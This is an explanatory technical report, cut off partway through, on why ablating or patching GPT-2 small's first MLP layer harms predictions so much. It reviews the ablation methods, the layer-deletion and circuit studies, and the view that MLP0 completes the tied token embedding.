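# Why the First MLP Layer of GPT-2 Has Such Large Causal Effects, and What Remains Unexplained

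## How GPT-2 processes a token, and how a component's importance is measured

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The models are weak by present standards, but their weights are public and fixed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the internal parts of neural networks compute, have for years used the smallest, GPT-2 small, as a standard model to study. It is a stack of 12 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). One odd, recurring result is that removing or corrupting the first MLP damages the model's predictions far more than doing the same to most of the other blocks.

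Researchers have offered four main explanations for the first MLP's large causal effects. It may complete processing that the token embedding only partly does; it may store common words and phrases; it may prepare the first position in the text for a special role in attention; or the usual measurements may overstate its importance. All four depend on details of GPT-2's architecture and on what it means to "remove" part of the model. This report numbers layers from 0, so the first MLP is MLP0 and the last is MLP11.

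### One token's way through the model

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 12 to 48 layers, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The paper lists the smallest, GPT-2 small, at 117 million parameters, but the matrices in the code add up to about 124 million. GPT-2's design largely follows the first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described a year earlier in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The exact order of operations is easiest to see in OpenAI's code, a copy of which is on DagsHub.

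GPT-2's tokenizer splits the text "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world" (with the space), which are tokens 15496 and 995 in a vocabulary of 50,257, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation shows. Token 995 is at position 1, counting from 0. The model looks up row 995 in a table that holds 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary; this row is the token embedding. It then adds row 1 of a second table, which has a row for each of the 1,024 positions a text can have. The model learns the numbers in both tables during training. The sum encodes the token and its position, but nothing yet about "Hello".

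That sum is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector of 768 numbers at each position to which every block adds its output. No block overwrites what is already there. Writing x for the stream, each layer does two things in order:

x ← x + Attention(LN₁(x))

x ← x + MLP(LN₂(x))

GPT-2 small repeats this 12 times, with separate weights in each layer. LN stands for layer normalization, or LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain g and bias b entry by entry:

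LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + 0.00001) + b

Here σ² is the variance of the entries and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A block therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its overall length. GPT-2 normalizes a copy of the stream at the input of each block, so the stream itself can grow from layer to layer. Removing a large vector from the stream also causes LayerNorm to scale up whatever remains before the next block receives it.

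Information moves between positions only in the attention blocks. Each block has 12 heads, and each head works in 64 dimensions. For a given position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, while a mask excludes later positions. The weights sum to 1. The head uses them to average vectors derived from those positions, then maps the result back to 768 numbers. At " world", attention block 0 adds to the stream whatever its heads extract from "Hello" and " world".

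MLP0 comes next. Every MLP in GPT-2 has the form

MLP(x) = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · LN(x) + b₁) + b₂

W₁ turns the 768 normalized numbers into 3,072, GELU is applied to each of those separately, and W₂ turns the results back into 768 numbers. GELU is a smooth curve whose output is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for clearly positive ones. Each of the 3,072 values is a neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, describe a neuron as reading from the stream through its row of W₁ and writing back through its column of W₂. The block's output is then a sum of 3,072 fixed vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b₂. One MLP holds about 4.7 million parameters, a little under 4 percent of the model.

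An MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Knittel and Pfister write the input to any neuron as a sum of contributions from everything upstream, divided by LayerNorm's denominator. That sum includes terms from more than 33,000 earlier neurons for a neuron in MLP11, but for a neuron in MLP0 it contains only the token embedding, the position vector, the output of attention block 0 and some constants. Information about other tokens can therefore reach MLP0 only through attention block 0. If that block's output is held constant, MLP0 becomes a lookup table with one fixed output for each pairing of token and position.

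After MLP0, the stream passes through eleven more layers and a final LayerNorm. The model then takes the dot product of the resulting vector with a 768-number vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives 50,257 scores, or logits. Softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The token vectors come from the same table that supplied the embeddings at the start, which is why the embeddings are called "tied". OpenAI's code uses a single variable in both places, and Radford and colleagues had already used one matrix for both in the first GPT. The model therefore uses the same row of numbers for a token as an input and as a candidate output, and the first of the four explanations builds on this fact.

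Because the stream is a running sum, the final vector before normalization is the token embedding plus the position vector plus 24 block outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this sum to divide each logit among the components. The dot product of a component's output with a token's output vector gives how much that component directly adds to the token's logit, which they call direct logit attribution. The division is exact only if we treat the final LayerNorm's denominator as a constant.

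### Replacing a component's output

Direct logit attribution covers only what a component adds to the answer in person, so to speak. To find out what else depends on it, researchers change its output and let the rest of the model run on. When the replacement is something uninformative, the procedure is an ablation. Three versions are common:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the output, so that the component adds nothing to the stream.
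- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component produced on some other text.

"Ablation" is a slightly misleading word for the last two, since the component still adds something to the residual stream, and Ferrando and colleagues prefer "intervention". Studies also differ in how they ablate. For example, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* does not ablate the first position, because the component's output there never varies with the input.

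The choice among the three matters more for GPT-2 than for most models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, so it need not be a component's neutral state. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much zero and mean ablation of small sets of units lowered accuracy on grammar tests. The two drops correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

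Activation patching uses the same operation with a chosen pair of texts. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". If copying an MLP's output from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France", that output was enough, in that setting, to carry the difference between the two cities. This is called denoising if Paris is the clean text, because an output from the clean run is put into the corrupted one. Noising puts an output from the corrupted run into the clean one, and tests whether the model still gives the right answer when one component has the wrong content.

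*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that noising and denoising do not, in general, give the same effect for a component. Write Y for the model's score on the task. Noising measures Y(clean) minus Y(clean, with the component corrupted); denoising measures Y(corrupted, with the component clean) minus Y(corrupted). The difference between them is an interaction term, the amount by which the component's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the model. When the paired sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.513 on a task with less similar pairs, which tests whether the model continues a span of years with a later year. These figures are for heads, not MLPs, but the paper attributes the disagreement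 to the residual stream, which carries information around every component, including MLP0, and mixes it with that component's output in later blocks.

### Measuring the damage

Three measures do most of the work in this literature, and they can disagree about the same ablation.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Training reduces this loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, so an ablation that raises the loss to about that level leaves the model no better than guessing at random. Each increase of 1 in the loss means the typical probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

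KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. If P(t) is the probability of token t before the intervention and Q(t) is the probability after it, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the probabilities don't change. The calculation doesn't use the correct token, so it also counts changes that improve the prediction.

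The logit difference is the score of a correct token minus the score of a chosen incorrect one, such as "France" minus "Italy". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), for example, defines the effect of an attention head as the logit difference in the normal run minus the logit difference after patching. The logit difference isolates one behaviour well, but it ignores the other 50,255 tokens. An ablation that lowers the scores of "France" and "Italy" equally leaves the difference unchanged, even if the model then predicts a comma instead.

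### Direct and indirect effects

Whatever the measure, the change in it after an ablation or a patch is the component's total effect, with every later block recomputing its output from the altered stream. The total has two parts. The direct effect runs through the component's own term in the final sum. The indirect effect runs through later components, which receive a different input and therefore add something different. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates them by exchanging the component's output only at the very end, just before the final normalization, when no later block can react. That gives the direct effect, and subtracting it from the total gives the indirect one. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "indirect effect" in another sense, from causal mediation analysis: the whole effect of a changed input that passes through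 a component, including the part that is direct in the sense just given.)

Some components have mainly direct effects. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and argues that the direct effect of the head it examines is the largest. The following example, which uses invented numbers and ignores LayerNorm, shows the opposite case.

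In a simplified example, the stream holds two numbers instead of 768. At the end, the second number is the logit difference, and the first does not affect the scores. The token starts as (0, 0.5). An early component E adds (4, 0.1). A later component L multiplies the first number by 1.5 and adds the result to the second. In a normal run, L adds 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the logit difference is 0.5 + 0.1 + 6 = 6.6.

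| What happens to E | L adds | Logit difference | Effect of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.6 | |
| Its output leaves the final sum only | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 (direct) |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 6.1 (total) |
| Mean ablation, average output (3, 0.1) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 (total) |

Under zero ablation, E has a direct effect of 0.1 and an indirect effect of 6.0. Direct logit attribution would treat E as unimportant and attribute nearly all of the result to L, even though L has no usable input without E. E's effect is only a quarter as large under mean ablation, because E's output on an average text is already close to what L needs here.

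Total effects also don't add up like shares of a whole. Zeroing L lowers the logit difference by 6.0, so the separate effects of E and L sum to 12.1, even though the logit difference was only 6.6 to begin with. In real models, ablating more components can even have a smaller effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must pick the right one of two names, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they ablated only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task.

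MLP0's early position makes it a natural candidate for a large indirect effect, because all 22 blocks after it receive a stream that contains its output. MLP11, by contrast, has no block after it, so it can act on the scores only directly and through the final LayerNorm. But MLP1 has 20 blocks after it, and having two more does not obviously explain why MLP0's effect would be much larger. A large measured effect could mean that MLP0 computes something the predictions need, or that the later blocks work poorly with whatever the experimenter put in its place.

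## What ablation and patching have found about the first MLP

The broadest measurements of this effect come from experiments that remove a model's entire first layer, both attention and MLP. Fewer experiments isolate MLP0, and most of those used GPT-2 small on one narrow task. The two groups should be considered separately because the damage from removing layer 0 could come from losing the attention block, from losing the MLP, or only from losing both.

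### Removing the whole first layer

The simplest test is to delete one layer at a time and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, did this with Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model from the research group EleutherAI. They replaced each layer in turn with the identity function, which passes the residual stream on unchanged and so amounts to zero-ablating the layer's attention and MLP blocks together. They measured cross-entropy loss on held-out text from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any of the other 31 raised the loss by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

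They ran the test in support of a view called iterative inference, on which each layer makes a small correction to a running guess about the next token. Let h_j be the residual stream at the input of layer j, F_j(h_j) what that layer adds, and ℒ(h) the loss the model would have if it made its prediction straight from h. To a first approximation, the loss at the end of a network is the loss at layer i plus one term for each later step:

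ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + Σ_j F_j(h_j) · ∂ℒ/∂h_j

A layer lowers the loss if its addition points against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's addition did so at least 95 percent of the time, although its cosine similarity with the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size. Many small corrections in roughly the right direction would explain why the model can still work without one of them, but not why it cannot work without the first layer, which is also a small correction by this measure. A likely reason is that the measure counts only the direct effect of a layer's addition on the prediction. It attributes the indirect effect, which is what later layers compute from that addition, to those later layers.

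Belrose and colleagues also point to a precedent in image recognition. In 2016 Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted layers from ResNets, image classifiers in which each layer adds to a running sum, as in a transformer. ResNets tolerated the deletions even when they had not been trained with layers randomly dropped, whereas networks without the running sum did not. The first layer was again exceptionally important, and Belrose and colleagues suggest that the phenomenon is general. If they are right, part of its cause is unrelated to language, since a ResNet has no tokens, tied embeddings or attention. But the two kinds of network could show the same effect for different reasons, and neither experiment tests for a common cause.

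The Pythia result has a caveat that Belrose and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper. Replacing activations with zeros can push a network into states it never meets in training, which can make a part that carries no useful information look important. They therefore use averages instead of zeros when they ablate single directions in the residual stream, but their layer deletions have no such safeguard.

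Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the test to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 12 to 48 layers, and to four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a million tokens from the Pile, they compared each altered model with the intact one by the KL divergence between their predictions, by how often both gave the same most likely token, and by the change in entropy. Entropy is the sum of −P(t) · ln P(t) over all tokens t. It is 0 when a model assigns all its probability to one token, and highest when it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

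They altered the models in two ways. One was deletion, again by zero ablation of a whole layer. The other was to swap two neighbouring layers, which removes nothing. If x is the stream at the start, and F₀ and F₁ are the functions that the first two layers compute, the difference is as follows:

| | Layer 0 receives | Layer 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | x | x + F₀(x) |
| Layer 0 deleted | (absent) | x |
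| Layers 0 and 1 swapped | x + F₁(x) | x |

Both changes to the first layer were catastrophic. The damaged models' predictions had very high entropy, with probability spread thinly over a great many tokens rather than concentrated on one constant token.

The swap is the more surprising of the two results, because layer 0 is still present and every layer from layer 2 onwards still receives an output from it. Either layer 1 works badly on raw embeddings, or layer 0 works badly on a stream that already contains layer 1's output, or both. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that layer 0's weights have to come first, rather than just somewhere near the start.

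Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. Without it, they write, the rest of the network is "blind to the immediate context" and receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The claim of blindness is too strong for GPT-2, because even the smallest model has 11 more attention blocks, each of which can fetch information from neighbouring tokens. The claim about unfamiliar inputs is more plausible, but zero ablation can't show how much of the damage they account for.

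The models were robust to interventions elsewhere. Deleting or swapping layers left 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy, a range that almost certainly excludes the first layer, and models with more layers kept more of their accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them. GPT-2 also tolerated the interventions better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so probably encourages redundancy. A GPT-2 layer also has fewer parameters than a Pythia layer, so deleting one removes less.

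The results for the last layer are somewhat mixed. Swapping the last two layers broke the Pythia models, with the same high-entropy predictions, while the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed largely the same. Later in the paper, Lad and colleagues say that removing the final layer also breaks the model. This seems at odds with the result of Belrose and colleagues, who found that removing the last layer of a Pythia model had little effect.

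### Removing or patching MLP0 alone

None of these experiments shows that the MLP is the part of the first layer that matters. Lad and colleagues came closer to testing this by zeroing MLPs and attention blocks separately in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. They plot KL divergence by layer but don't give a value for MLP0, and their comment on the MLP curves is about the final layers. Ablating an MLP there increased the divergence, which they interpret as a sign that neurons in those layers depend on one another.

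They also found that, across 11 models, the vectors MLPs add to the stream grow longer with depth and are longest near the end. The length of the missing vector therefore can't by itself explain why ablating MLP0 does so much damage, since ablating late MLPs would then do more. The vector's length relative to the rest of the stream could still matter, because LayerNorm discards the stream's overall length and little else has entered the stream by the time MLP0 runs.

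The clearest result for MLP0 on its own comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper about attention heads. It studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main wrong answer is "John", the repeated subject. The test sentences were built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable on a typical sentence.

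Wang and colleagues knocked out components by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with an average. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in the name slots, so that no name was the obvious answer. At the position of "Mary", the average keeps what MLP0 computes for any first name but loses what it computes for "Mary" in particular. The token embedding of "Mary" remains in the residual stream. They didn't use zero ablation because later components might depend on an average activation as a constant, and because zero ablation gave noisy results when they tried it.

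Even with this fairly gentle replacement, knocking out MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, so GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. When Wang and colleagues knocked out each of the other MLPs individually, none seemed to play a big role. When they kept MLP0 and knocked out the other 11 together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as probable as the right one. They describe the effect of knocking out MLP0 alone as similar.

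The negative score is odd, because a model that could not distinguish the two names would score around 0. GPT-2 small without MLP0 must still have some information about the names, since it favours the one that occurs twice. Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to future work, and their experiments do not show which step goes wrong.

The small effects of the other MLPs may understate their importance. In the same model, on the same task, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that do most to promote the right name, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. Later MLPs may compensate for one another in a similar way. That would explain why knocking out any one of the 11 has little effect, while knocking out all of them ruins performance. No other component seems to compensate for MLP0, and this could contribute as much to its large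 effect as the importance of what it computes.

MLP0's output at the name positions can affect the answer only through attention heads that carry information from there to the last position. Wang and colleagues trace the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Two are in attention block 0, which runs before MLP0, and help detect the repeated name. The other 24 receive a residual stream that contains MLP0's output.

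Apart from the knockouts just described, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact, so their circuit consists of 26 heads and all 12 MLPs. In one test, they took the stream at a name's position just after MLP0, passed it through the weights of a single head as if that head had attended only to the name, and converted the result into token scores. For the three heads that promote the right name, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. So after MLP0 has run, the name is in a form that these heads can copy. Showing that MLP0 put it in that form would require running the same test on the stream before MLP0.

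*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), a second circuit study, follows MLP0's output further. It prompts GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. It averaged 81.7 percent on 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years.

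Hanna and colleagues mainly used path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced. Unlike ordinary activation patching, it changes a component's output along one chosen route and leaves every other route alone. They ran each sentence a second time with the last two digits of the start year replaced by "01". They could then, for example, send MLP10's "01" output to the final scores while MLP11 still received the normal one. Patching a component that normally carries the year 32 pushes the model towards accepting every ending above 01, which lowers the score.

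Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. MLPs 8 to 11 contributed most to the scores directly, along with one head in layer 9. These MLPs act at the last position of the sentence, and heads in layers 5 to 9 bring them the start year by attending to the position of "32". The year information in those heads came mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 at that position, along with three heads of attention block 0. MLPs 1, 2 and 3 each relied on the MLPs before them, except that MLP2 did not rely on MLP1. MLP0 relied on none of the heads in attention block 0, so Hanna and colleagues infer that it depends primarily on the token embeddings.

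Researchers tested the proposed circuit by feeding the "01" sentence to everything outside it. The model still scored 71.5 percent, slightly below the 72.7 percent it scored with a shorter circuit that began at the attention heads and took their input as given.

In this task, MLP0 processes the start year at the year's own position, and later components carry the result to the end of the sentence. That confirms the indirect route but doesn't isolate MLP0's role, because the account treats MLPs 0 to 3 as a group. The patch also removes less than a knockout would, since it removes only what distinguishes "32" from "01". If MLP0 also marks the token as a two-digit number, that part of its output is much the same in both runs, and the patch leaves it in place. For the same reason, the finding that MLP0 did not need attention block 0 applies to the identity of the year and may not hold for everything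 else MLP0 computes.

The broadest claim about MLP0 is an informal one by Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, the software library Lad and colleagues used for their experiments. In a discussion under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a post on the Alignment Forum, someone asked what he meant by calling MLP0 basically part of the embedding. He answered, with "medium confidence", that GPT-2 doesn't use attention block 0 for much and that MLP0 contains most of the information about the token at each position. As an example, he wrote that ablating MLP0 "completely kills performance", while ablating other MLPs doesn't. When asked whether this held across the GPT-2 sizes, he said he hadn't checked. He didn't give an ablation method, dataset or loss. His claim agrees with what Wang and colleagues found, but it is a researcher's impression of a model he knew well and shouldn't be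 cited as a measurement.

Later circuit work on GPT-2 small has concentrated on components other than the first MLP. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, from 2025, builds its circuits from attention heads alone and lists the omission of MLPs among its limitations. Two attention heads in layer 0 and three in layer 11 belonged to the circuit in every grammatical setting, and ablating these shared heads made performance drop drastically. Some of the damage from deleting the whole of layer 0 could therefore come from its attention block, at least on grammar.

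In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the greater-than task, which it chose because the known circuit relies so heavily on MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs with a set of learned features, few of which are active at once, so researchers can draw a graph of which features influence which. The graph describes how information passes through the MLPs, but measuring how much worse GPT-2 would predict without MLP0 still requires an ablation.

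### Zeros, averages, neighbouring layers and larger models

Lad and colleagues ablated with zeros on general text, and Wang and colleagues ablated with averages on sentences about names. None of the studies above compares the two replacements for the same MLP, on the same text, with the same measure. Such a comparison would help separate two possible sources of the damage. Write MLP0's output at a position as m + d, where m is its average over many texts and d is whatever varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only d. If the loss rose steeply under zeros and much less under averages, most of the damage would come from removing a constant that later blocks depend on. If it rose steeply under both, GPT-2 would need the part of the output that depends on the token.

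The knockout by Wang and colleagues is evidence for the second possibility. Because they averaged within a template, their averages preserved more than the constant part, yet the model still failed. So the large effect of MLP0 in GPT-2 small is not merely a result of replacing its output with zeros. But this evidence comes from one task, which depends on telling names apart. The knockout might do less harm when the next word hardly depends on the identity of any single token.

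The extreme sensitivity seems to belong to the first layer, not to early layers in general. Deleting layer 1 or layer 2 hardly affected Pythia 6.9B, and knocking out MLP1 or MLP2 alone did little to the name task in GPT-2 small. Lad and colleagues describe catastrophic sensitivity as the mark of a whole early stage of processing, with fuzzy boundaries, but the catastrophic effect they report is in the first layer. A component can matter without being irreplaceable. In the greater-than circuit, for example, MLPs 1 to 3 help to pass on the start year, but a researcher looking only for large losses from single deletions might well miss them.

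In the larger GPT-2 models, there is good evidence that the first layer has an unusually large effect, but little evidence that MLP0 is responsible. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in all four model sizes. Deleting one of the other layers does less damage in deeper models, so the contrast between the first layer and the rest should be at least as sharp in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 small. However, the evidence for MLP0's role includes a sign reversal that Wang and colleagues found only in GPT-2 small.

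| Model | What was removed or changed | Method | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Each of the 32 layers in turn | Identity function in place of the layer | Layer 0 crucial; hardly any rise in loss for the others | Belrose and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (four sizes), Pythia (four sizes) | Layer 0 | Zero ablation | Catastrophic; very high-entropy predictions | Lad and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (four sizes), Pythia (four sizes) | Order of layers 0 and 1 | Swap | Catastrophic; very high-entropy predictions | Lad and colleagues |
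| GPT-2 XL, Pythia 1.4B | Each MLP in turn | Zero ablation | KL divergence increases in the final layers; no figure for MLP0 | Lad and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | MLP0 | Mean ablation, name task | Logit difference goes from 3.56 to below zero | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | Each of MLPs 1 to 11 in turn | Mean ablation, name task | Little effect | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | MLPs 1 to 11 together | Mean ablation, name task | Logit difference falls to −1.1 | Wang and colleagues |
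| GPT-2 small | Start year in the output of MLPs 0 to 3 | Path patching, greater-than task | These MLPs supply the year to the heads that carry it | Hanna and colleagues |
| GPT-2, size not given | MLP0 | Ablation of unstated type | "Completely kills performance" | Nanda's comment under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* |

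## First view: the first MLP completes the token embedding

When Wang and colleagues averaged away what MLP0 computes for a particular name, GPT-2 small began to favour the wrong name, even though the right name's token embedding was still in the residual stream. Later layers could in principle have identified the name from that embedding, but evidently didn't do so well enough. One explanation is that MLP0 turns the embedding into the vector that later layers use to tell which token is at a position. Ablating MLP0 would then do nearly as much damage as hiding the tokens.

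McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) state this view most explicitly in *Copy Suppression*. Citing the circuit studies of the name task and the greater-than task, they write that when a circuit in GPT-2 small depends on the input token, MLP0's output is often more important than the embedding. They call this counter-intuitive, since the embedding is meant to represent the token. Neel Nanda puts the same idea more loosely, remarking that MLP0 is basically part of the embedding.

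If the view is right, most of MLP0's effect should be indirect, through later layers. A tutorial in the TransformerLens documentation uses direct logit attribution on eight prompts from the name task. It divides an average logit difference of 3.55 among the blocks, and only the attention blocks contribute noticeably. MLP0's direct contribution therefore barely favours either name, although the task fails when MLP0's output no longer identifies the names. This is weak support for the view, because any account in which later layers depend on MLP0 would predict the same.

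### Two versions of the effective embedding

Write eᵢ for the embedding of token i, which is one row of the embedding table W_E. In a normal run MLP0 receives eᵢ together with the position vector and the output of attention block 0. McDougall and colleagues leave those out and apply MLP0 to the embedding alone:

mᵢ = MLP0(eᵢ)

Applying MLP0 to every token's embedding gives a second table the same size as W_E, written MLP0(W_E) and called the effective embedding. Each row depends only on its own token because attention is switched off.

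Other researchers use the sum eᵢ + mᵢ, or W_E + MLP0(W_E) for the whole table. This is what the residual stream would hold after layer 0 if the position vector and attention block 0 added nothing. If MLP0's output replaces the embedding as the source of the token's identity, mᵢ alone should be a good stand-in for what later layers receive, but if it only supplements the embedding, the sum is needed. How much the choice matters depends on the relative lengths of eᵢ and mᵢ and the angle between them, because LayerNorm preserves only the direction of the residual stream vector.

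### Why tied embeddings might need completing

Training could in principle have put whatever the later layers need into the embedding table, leaving MLP0 free for other work. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that GPT-2 also uses the table to score its predictions.

Suppose GPT-2 had no attention blocks, MLPs or position vectors. After reading token i, it would normalize eᵢ and take its dot product with the embedding of every candidate token j. The final LayerNorm has a learned gain g and bias b, and TransformerLens shows how to move both into the output step, so that the gain rescales the output vectors and the bias becomes a constant for each token. If the entries of each embedding average zero, the score of j after i is

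z(j | i) = S(i, j) / sᵢ + cⱼ, where S(i, j) = Σₖ gₖ eᵢₖ eⱼₖ

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of the entries of eᵢ, and cⱼ is the dot product of eⱼ with b. The constant cⱼ roughly reflects how common token j is. In the real GPT-2 small, it gives "John" a logit about 1 higher than "Mary", whatever the text.

S(i, j) is a dot product weighted by the gains, so S(i, j) = S(j, i). The other two quantities can't correct for this symmetry. The scale sᵢ multiplies S(i, j) by the same factor for every j, and cⱼ adds the same amount to token j's score after every token. Since sᵢ is always positive, if "New" raises the score of "York" above its baseline c, then "York" must also raise the score of "New" above its own baseline. But in English, "New York" is common and "York New" is not.

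The formula also favours repetition. If the gains are positive, the weighted sum of squares Σₖ gₖ (eᵢₖ − eⱼₖ)² can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

S(i, j) ≤ ½ [S(i, i) + S(j, j)]

So S(i, j) can't be greater than both S(i, i) and S(j, j). Baselines aside, this means that for at least one token in any pair, a repeat of that token scores at least as high as the other token. GPT-2's real table behaves much like this. A participant in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the comment thread where Nanda gave his opinion of MLP0, reports that multiplying the embedding table by its own transpose gives a near-perfect autoencoder, meaning that the highest-scoring output is nearly always the input token. Exceptions occur when another token's vector points in almost the same direction but is longer. For example, the top output for some words that begin with a space is the same word without the space.

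A two-dimensional example without LayerNorm shows how an MLP can help. The embedding of "New" is (2, 1) and that of "York" is (1, 2). The MLP has two neurons and replaces GELU with the simpler ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Neuron A computes the first coordinate minus the second, so its activation is 1 for "New" and 0 for "York". When its activation is 1, it adds (−2, 2) to the residual stream. Neuron B computes the second coordinate minus the first, so its activation is 0 for "New" and 1 for "York", where it adds (−2, −2).

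| Token just read | MLP | Final vector | Score of "New" | Score of "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | None | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| "York" | None | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| "New" | A and B | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| "York" | A and B | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

Without the MLP, "New" and "York" each predict themselves first and the other second, with matching scores. With the MLP, "New" predicts "York", while "York" predicts neither, so another word such as "City" can be the top prediction. Both cases use the same embedding table. The MLP removes the symmetry because it transforms the input vector but not the output vectors.

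With only two tokens, a linear map would work just as well. But suppose a third token has the vector (3, 3), the sum of the other two. A linear map that adds (−2, 2) for "New" and (−2, −2) for "York" must add (−4, 0) for the third token, whether or not that helps. Neurons A and B are both inactive for (3, 3), so they add nothing to it. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, so most of them must be linear combinations of others, and a nonlinear map can change each one far more independently.

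McDougall and colleagues make this argument briefly in a footnote. They credit Nelson Elhage and colleagues with showing, in 2021, that a transformer with tied embeddings and no layers can't perfectly model pairs of adjacent words. They conclude only that tying the embeddings may change how the model "learns certain tasks".

That caution is justified, because the argument shows only that some block has to break the symmetry, not that MLP0 has to. An attention head or a later MLP could help. The pull towards repetition also persists through the whole model, since eᵢ remains in the sum that produces the final scores. McDougall and colleagues suggest that a few late attention heads may have formed partly to cancel it, although they present this as one of three speculative theories and note that similar heads exist in models whose embeddings are not tied. Nanda suggests that in GPT-Neo, which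 also has tied embeddings, the last block could be part of the output step, just as MLP0 is part of the embedding in GPT-2. He bases this on the fact that token scores computed from GPT-Neo's residual stream make little sense until the last block has run.

Every later block needs to know the token, so converting the embedding once, at the start, would be efficient. This matters only if the shared table is a poor input as well as a symmetric one. The best evidence that it is a poor input comes from *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, one with tied embeddings and one with separate input and output tables. After fitting a linear map between each pair of tables, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of the vectors for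 the same token. The tied table had an average similarity of 0.719 to the separate output table, but only 0.525 to the separate input table. Comparing the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B gave a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.637 against 0.507.

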